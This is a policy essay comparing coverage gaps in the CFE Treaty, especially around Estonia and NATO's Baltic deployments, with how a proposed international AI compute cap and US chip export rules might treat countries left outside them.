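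This supports part of a Baltic and Polish objection, reported by Kacprzyk and Kulesa, that regional limits could preserve Russia's military advantage. The adapted treaty would have done little to reduce that advantage, because Russia's national ceiling was 6,350 tanks for the treaty area alone, while its ground forces had about 2,700 in the whole country in 2017. Russia could have complied and still had many times more tanks near the border than NATO had in the Baltic states.

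### Empty but not harmless

By these counts, the gap was nearly empty until 2017. It was not necessarily harmless, because governments plan for the forces an opponent could send as well as those already there. The four fighters at Siauliai were no threat to St Petersburg, but NATO could send more aircraft to their base without giving notice under the treaty.

NATO also made this option easier to use. By 2016 it was setting up small headquarters in the Baltic states and elsewhere in Eastern Europe to receive reinforcements, and the United States was storing vehicles for troops who could arrive by air. A Russian planner who counted only the soldiers present would have underestimated the force NATO could assemble. NATO sent companies, then battlegroups and then a brigade, and did not need Russia's agreement for any of them.

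But moving a large NATO ground force into the Baltic states would have been slow. Richter puts the journey from Poland at 600 to 1,000 kilometres, through a corridor about 70 kilometres wide between Kaliningrad and Belarus. Russia could bring in reinforcements on its own railways, and it would probably have seen a large NATO build-up in time to respond, even without treaty notifications. The possibility of a NATO deployment therefore gave Russia more reason to want information and limits than to expect a surprise attack.

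NATO's defenders can also point to the order of events. The alliance had the legal right to station large forces in the Baltic states from March 2004, but sent no ground combat units to stay there until Russia had seized Crimea. It sent battlegroups three years after the seizure, and Germany committed a permanent brigade after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *The Art of the Possible* (2022), published by the American research institute FPRI, Western governments offered to return to conventional arms control in late 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine. Russia demanded that NATO return to its 1990s force posture and stop enlarging, and then invaded. If Russia's main concern had been the lack of limits in places such as Estonia, it would have had good reason to explore the offer.

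The timing is strong evidence that Russia's use of force prompted the deployments, but weaker evidence that NATO had been deliberately holding back before then. NATO members were cutting their armies and fighting in Afghanistan, so they might not have stationed forces in the Baltic states even without a promise to Russia. Russia rejects the explanation that NATO was protecting the Baltic states. According to Richter, Russia saw the deployments after 2014 as part of a wider effort to punish it for its actions in Ukraine.

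The Baltic governments worried that the gap held too little equipment. Stoicescu and Praks argue that a regional imbalance can invite aggression if Russia believes it could seize territory before reinforcements arrive. They wanted NATO to have enough forces in place to deny Russia a quick victory, without matching Russia's numbers. By this reasoning, a few hundred more allied tanks in 2013 might have made the region safer, although Russia would have seen them as confirming its fears.

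Small numbers of weapons matter more when the feared conflict is local. The OSCE Network of Think Tanks and Academic Institutions' *Reducing the Risks of Conventional Deterrence in Europe* (2018) found that both sides now feared attacks across a border where Russian and NATO forces were close together, rather than the large-scale offensive across the continent that the CFE Treaty had been designed to prevent. In such an attack, a company of 14 tanks could determine who controls a border town, even though it is insignificant in a European total of tens of thousands.

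Such an attack may not require heavy weapons. Rosenbach and colleagues describe how Russia might seize the Estonian border city of Narva with unmarked fighters in civilian vehicles, supported by small drones, electronic jamming and shoulder-fired missiles. The CFE Treaty would have counted none of this equipment, even if Estonia had joined.

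## Could a cap on AI compute tolerate countries left outside it?

A compute cap would limit the computing power available for developing AI. Developers train large AI systems by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips, and systems trained with more calculations have tended to be more capable. A cap could limit how many chips a country's companies own, how many chips are on its territory, or how many calculations a developer may use to train one system. Caps on ownership and location would resemble the adapted treaty's national and territorial ceilings. A cap on training has no equivalent in the CFE Treaty, which limited how many tanks a state had but not how much it used them.

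Like the treaty, any such cap would bind only the countries that accepted it. No published work appears to compare the CFE Treaty with limits on AI, so the comparison made here is untested. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws on arms-control scholarship more generally to examine how states could verify limits on AI, and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". The analogy can help work out what inspectors would need to see, but it is not evidence that governments want to restrain themselves.

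### What governments had agreed by November 2026

No binding international cap on compute appears to have existed at the end of November 2026, and the United States and China had agreed on much less. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough.

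Four days before the summit, the US State Department announced a declaration with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's Foreign Ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials had discussed an emergency channel in September for the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working.

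The evidence on how a cap might treat outsiders therefore comes from proposals and from American export rules.

### What the draft agreements would do about outsiders

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building an AI system that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared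 and monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In the blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) also argues that a unilateral slowdown would not work.

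The agreement would deal with a country that refuses to join mainly by depriving it of chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members, and sales of other advanced chips to non-members would need authorisation. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be strict even among members, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Each sale would need the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China.

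Estonia could receive any number of allied tanks while outside the CFE Treaty, but a country outside the AI agreement could legally buy almost no AI chips from its members. The draft agreement also allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. An outsider would not have agreed to that rule, so members would have to impose it. They would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the outsider's AI project. Every member would have to assist "reasonable measures" of this kind, or at least not impede them. The CFE Treaty gave its members no comparable right to act against Estonia.

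The draft is more lenient about remote use. A non-member could still rent chips in a member country, because inspectors would monitor those chips. Members could withdraw this access if necessary.

The main rule for companies operating abroad is that a member must not let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the training limits. An American company that rented chips in a non-member country would probably remain within American jurisdiction. It is more debatable whether a subsidiary registered in that country would.

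Access to chips is also the main reward for joining, along with benefits such as security. The Executive Council would decide by consensus, so the United States and China would each have a veto. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. A small council would avoid the kind of deadlock that kept the adapted treaty out of force, but most members would have little say in the rules for their own data centres.

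Taiwan would be the most awkward outsider, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its international status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without becoming a member. It already does something similar under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The CFE Treaty never offered such a status, though one might have suited Estonia while ratification of the adapted treaty was pending.

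Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also relies on controlling the supply of chips. It proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency. Members would restrict exports of powerful hardware to non-members and could offer one another technical help. Like the CFE Treaty's limits, the agency's limits would have legal force only in member countries, and the plan depends on export controls to compensate for this weakness.

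*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was one of the first attempts to write treaty language for such a cap, and it borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying jurisdictions in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a paper cited in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Certification would let other governments see that a country outside the system had not qualified.

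The proposals of late 2026 focus more on checking compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be verified and independently audited. Such checks would help with a country outside the cap only if it let the auditors in, or if the companies using its data centres came from countries that required an audit.

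### The American attempt at country quotas

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an export control that limited AI chips country by country. It was called the AI Diffusion Framework, or often the Diffusion Rule. BIS set each country's quota in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 chip has a TPP of 15,824.

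The rule divided the world into three tiers. In the top tier, 18 American allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries were in the middle tier and had quotas, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They could obtain more chips if the companies supplying computing power met strict security and reporting standards, or if their government reached an understanding with the United States. The bottom tier, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* labels "No Ticket", would have had little or no access to chips.

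The quotas took account of ownership as well as location. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS would normally have approved exports to companies with headquarters in a top-tier country. For a company based in a middle-tier country, the decision would have depended on whether the country had used up its quota.

The United States did not need the consent of the countries concerned, because it was restricting its own exports. Poland had negotiated its own tank ceilings in 1999, but it had no say over its chip quota. This made the system quick to create but also unpopular. In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Bean lists Poland and Portugal, both American allies in NATO, among the countries in the middle tier, along with Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India.

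The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce Department officials said it would have burdened companies with new requirements and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs*. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The government never enforced the quotas, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. But the episode shows that a quota system run by one supplier can disappear when that supplier's government changes.

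The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with a gap in the earlier American controls. Those controls restricted chip exports to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and certain other countries wherever they received the chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent someone else's chips in a third country, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been doing so, including in Southeast Asia.

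Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will supply more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole.

The United States has thus added a test based on the user to its tests of location and ownership. The new rule is a working example of how a government can try to count computing power beyond its borders. It is not a compute cap, because American companies can still use as many chips as they like and BIS can license larger amounts for Chinese companies.

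### How chips differ from tanks

Distance from Russia helped determine which gaps in the CFE Treaty caused trouble, so Slovenia's absence mattered much less than Estonia's. Distance would matter less for a cap on AI compute, because chips can be used from another continent. A tank in Estonia would have had to cross the border to do any harm, but a company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia, train an AI system there and copy the finished model home as a file.

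The countries that matter for a compute cap are those where companies can get enough chips and electricity. CSIS notes that providers of computing power go where electricity is cheap, building is easy and governments offer financial incentives, and that such places may not share American priorities. Leaving out a small country far from both the United States and China could therefore weaken the cap more than leaving out one that borders either.

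Chips can also fill a gap faster, because a company can rent chips that are already there instead of building or shipping any. BIS has tried to prevent this. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can require a new authorisation if their owner begins supplying them to a restricted customer. Building from nothing would take much longer. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to create the infrastructure for superintelligence if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them.

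The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think authorities could find clusters of different sizes. The last column gives the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations if, as they assume, the chips run at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers. The times don't account for losses from coordinating large numbers of chips.

| Cluster size in H100s | How easy it would be to find | Time to reach 10^24 calculations |
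|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 117 days |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years |

Under the adapted treaty, inspectors could visit an oversized tank deployment in Poland starting on its thirtieth day. By then, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could have completed two prohibited training runs.

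The problem would be worse in a country outside the cap. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s by themselves, but that they would need help from the local authorities to find smaller ones. A country outside the cap would not have promised that help, though it might still publish some information voluntarily. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

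A satellite photograph of tanks in Estonia would have shown Russia most of what it wanted to know, but a photograph of even a large, well-known data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a new AI system or answering customers' questions with an old one. Measuring electricity, heat and network traffic from outside would provide some clues, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of inspectors, cameras and monitoring devices built into the chips.

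Ownership of compute is also harder to establish than ownership of tanks. Tanks belong to governments, and the Soviet Union could promise in 1991 to count its tanks in the Baltic states because everybody knew which tanks were Soviet. But an American company might own a cluster in Malaysia that a Singaporean company operates and rents to a third company, which uses it to train a model for a Chinese customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the new American rule covers such intermediaries. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

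Smuggling makes records of ownership and location less reliable. BIS now requires licences for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts American companies that report their shipments every month. Singapore's inclusion is awkward for the United States because the State Department had announced Singapore as a partner against smuggling only the day before. BIS's assessment of risk does not establish how many chips have gone missing, but it suggests that a government's signature on an agreement may not be enough to keep chips where they are supposed to be.

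If the main chip suppliers belonged to a compute cap, an outsider would gain more by joining it than Estonia would have gained by joining the CFE Treaty. Estonia could receive allied tanks without joining, but hardly any country can make its own AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine critical to producing them. Members that controlled these companies could offer outsiders a strong reason to join. Their bargaining position would weaken if China stayed out, because it is developing its own chip production.

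Staying outside a cap would also be profitable. If a cap restricted what companies could do at home, they would pay more to use chips in a country without one. Each country that joined would reduce competition among the rest, so the last outsider might profit most. Estonia had no similar way to profit from being outside the CFE Treaty.

### An example with 200,000 chips

Suppose countries A and B each accept a cap equivalent to 1,000,000 H100s. Companies from A own 950,000 and companies from B own 1,000,000, all of which they keep in their own country and use themselves. Somebody then installs another 200,000 chips in country C, which has not joined. Whether A or B has exceeded its cap depends on whether chips count towards the country where they are located, their owner's country or their user's country.

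| Cluster of 200,000 chips in C | Excess by location | Excess by owner | Excess by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company from A owns and uses it | none | A: 150,000 | A: 150,000 |
| A company from C owns it and rents it to one from A | none | none | A: 150,000 |
| A company from A owns it and rents it to one from B | none | A: 150,000 | B: 200,000 |
| A company from A owns it, uses half and rents half to users in C | none | A: 150,000 | A: 50,000 |
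| A company from C owns and uses it | none | none | none |

Under the CFE Treaty's rule of counting by location, none of these cases would exceed the cap, even if the cluster were ten times as large.

Counting compute by owner works like the Soviet promise of 1991. It covers a company from A that builds its own cluster in C, but the company could escape the limit by selling the cluster to an independent local firm and renting it back. Setting up a branch in C would not be enough, since American rules already apply to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is in a restricted country.

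Counting by user closes that loophole and assigns the excess to the country that uses the computing power. It is also fairer to A when its company supplies hospitals or universities in C. But it requires the most information, because renters can change from week to week and the records are held in a country that has made no commitments. A and B would probably have to get the records through the supplier, as the United States does by refusing chips to any data centre that will not identify its customers.

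A and B could combine the tests by counting each chip towards both its owner's cap and its user's cap. If a company from A rented the cluster to one from B, the same 200,000 chips would put A 150,000 over its cap and B 200,000 over. The adapted treaty double-counted American tanks in Poland in the same way, so this need not be a mistake. But double-counting chips would discourage companies from building in C, even for harmless purposes.

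No method of counting covers the last case, in which C's own company owns and uses the chips. A and B could only refuse to sell the company more chips, persuade C to accept inspections, or threaten C.

The example also shows the limits of counting chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 200,000 H100s would reach 10^24 calculations in about 84 minutes. If the cap is meant to prevent any training run of that size, it makes little difference whether the excess is 50,000 chips or 200,000.

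### How large a gap could a cap tolerate?

The answer depends on what the cap is for. If A and B mainly want to stop each other from gaining an advantage, they might accept the 200,000 chips in C, especially if both have equal access to them. Those chips equal a tenth of the 2,000,000 that A and B are allowed between them. Scher and colleagues want to prevent even one dangerous system from existing, so for them "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the total.

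Any workable cap would tolerate some gap. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. This spares hobbyists, and a cluster of that size would take two years to reach the prohibited level. The American licensing threshold of November 2026 is about 47 times as high, and a cluster just below it could reach the prohibited level in about 15 days. That threshold would be far too high for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, but BIS chose it to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese companies.

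Requiring every country to join would also give the last ones to sign a lot of bargaining power. Scher and colleagues estimate that a United States–China agreement without wider enforcement might hold for only a couple of years. They consider that inadequate, but a government that wanted time to test AI systems or write laws might find two years worthwhile. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages, so it would have gaps at first.

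Gaps in coverage might also shrink on their own. Unlike tanks, which can remain usable for decades, AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country outside the cap that could not buy new ones would gradually lose its capacity. This depends on effective export controls, and the concern about chips being diverted through Singapore and Malaysia is a reason for caution.

The case against tolerating gaps is stronger for compute than it was for tanks, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds every year. To keep the same protection, members would have to lower the 16-chip threshold at the same rate, and within three years it would be below a single H100. Scher and colleagues' draft tries to avoid this by restricting research as well as chips. But researchers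 in a country outside the cap could continue their work and publish it, which would weaken the cap everywhere.

The results of a single training run can spread in the same way. If a company in C trained a dangerous system and released it publicly, people in A and B could download it, and their governments could not recall the copies. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that developers have released. A country outside the cap that had no chips for ten years and then had 10,000 for two days could therefore do lasting damage, whereas NATO allies could have withdrawn any tanks they sent to Estonia.

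An uncovered country may cause suspicion even if it does nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips. If a close American partner stayed outside the cap and had large data centres, China would have to consider what American companies could do there, much as Russia considered what NATO could send to Estonia. The United States could promise to count its companies' chips in that country, but this would help only if China could check, and China would need the partner's permission to send inspectors.
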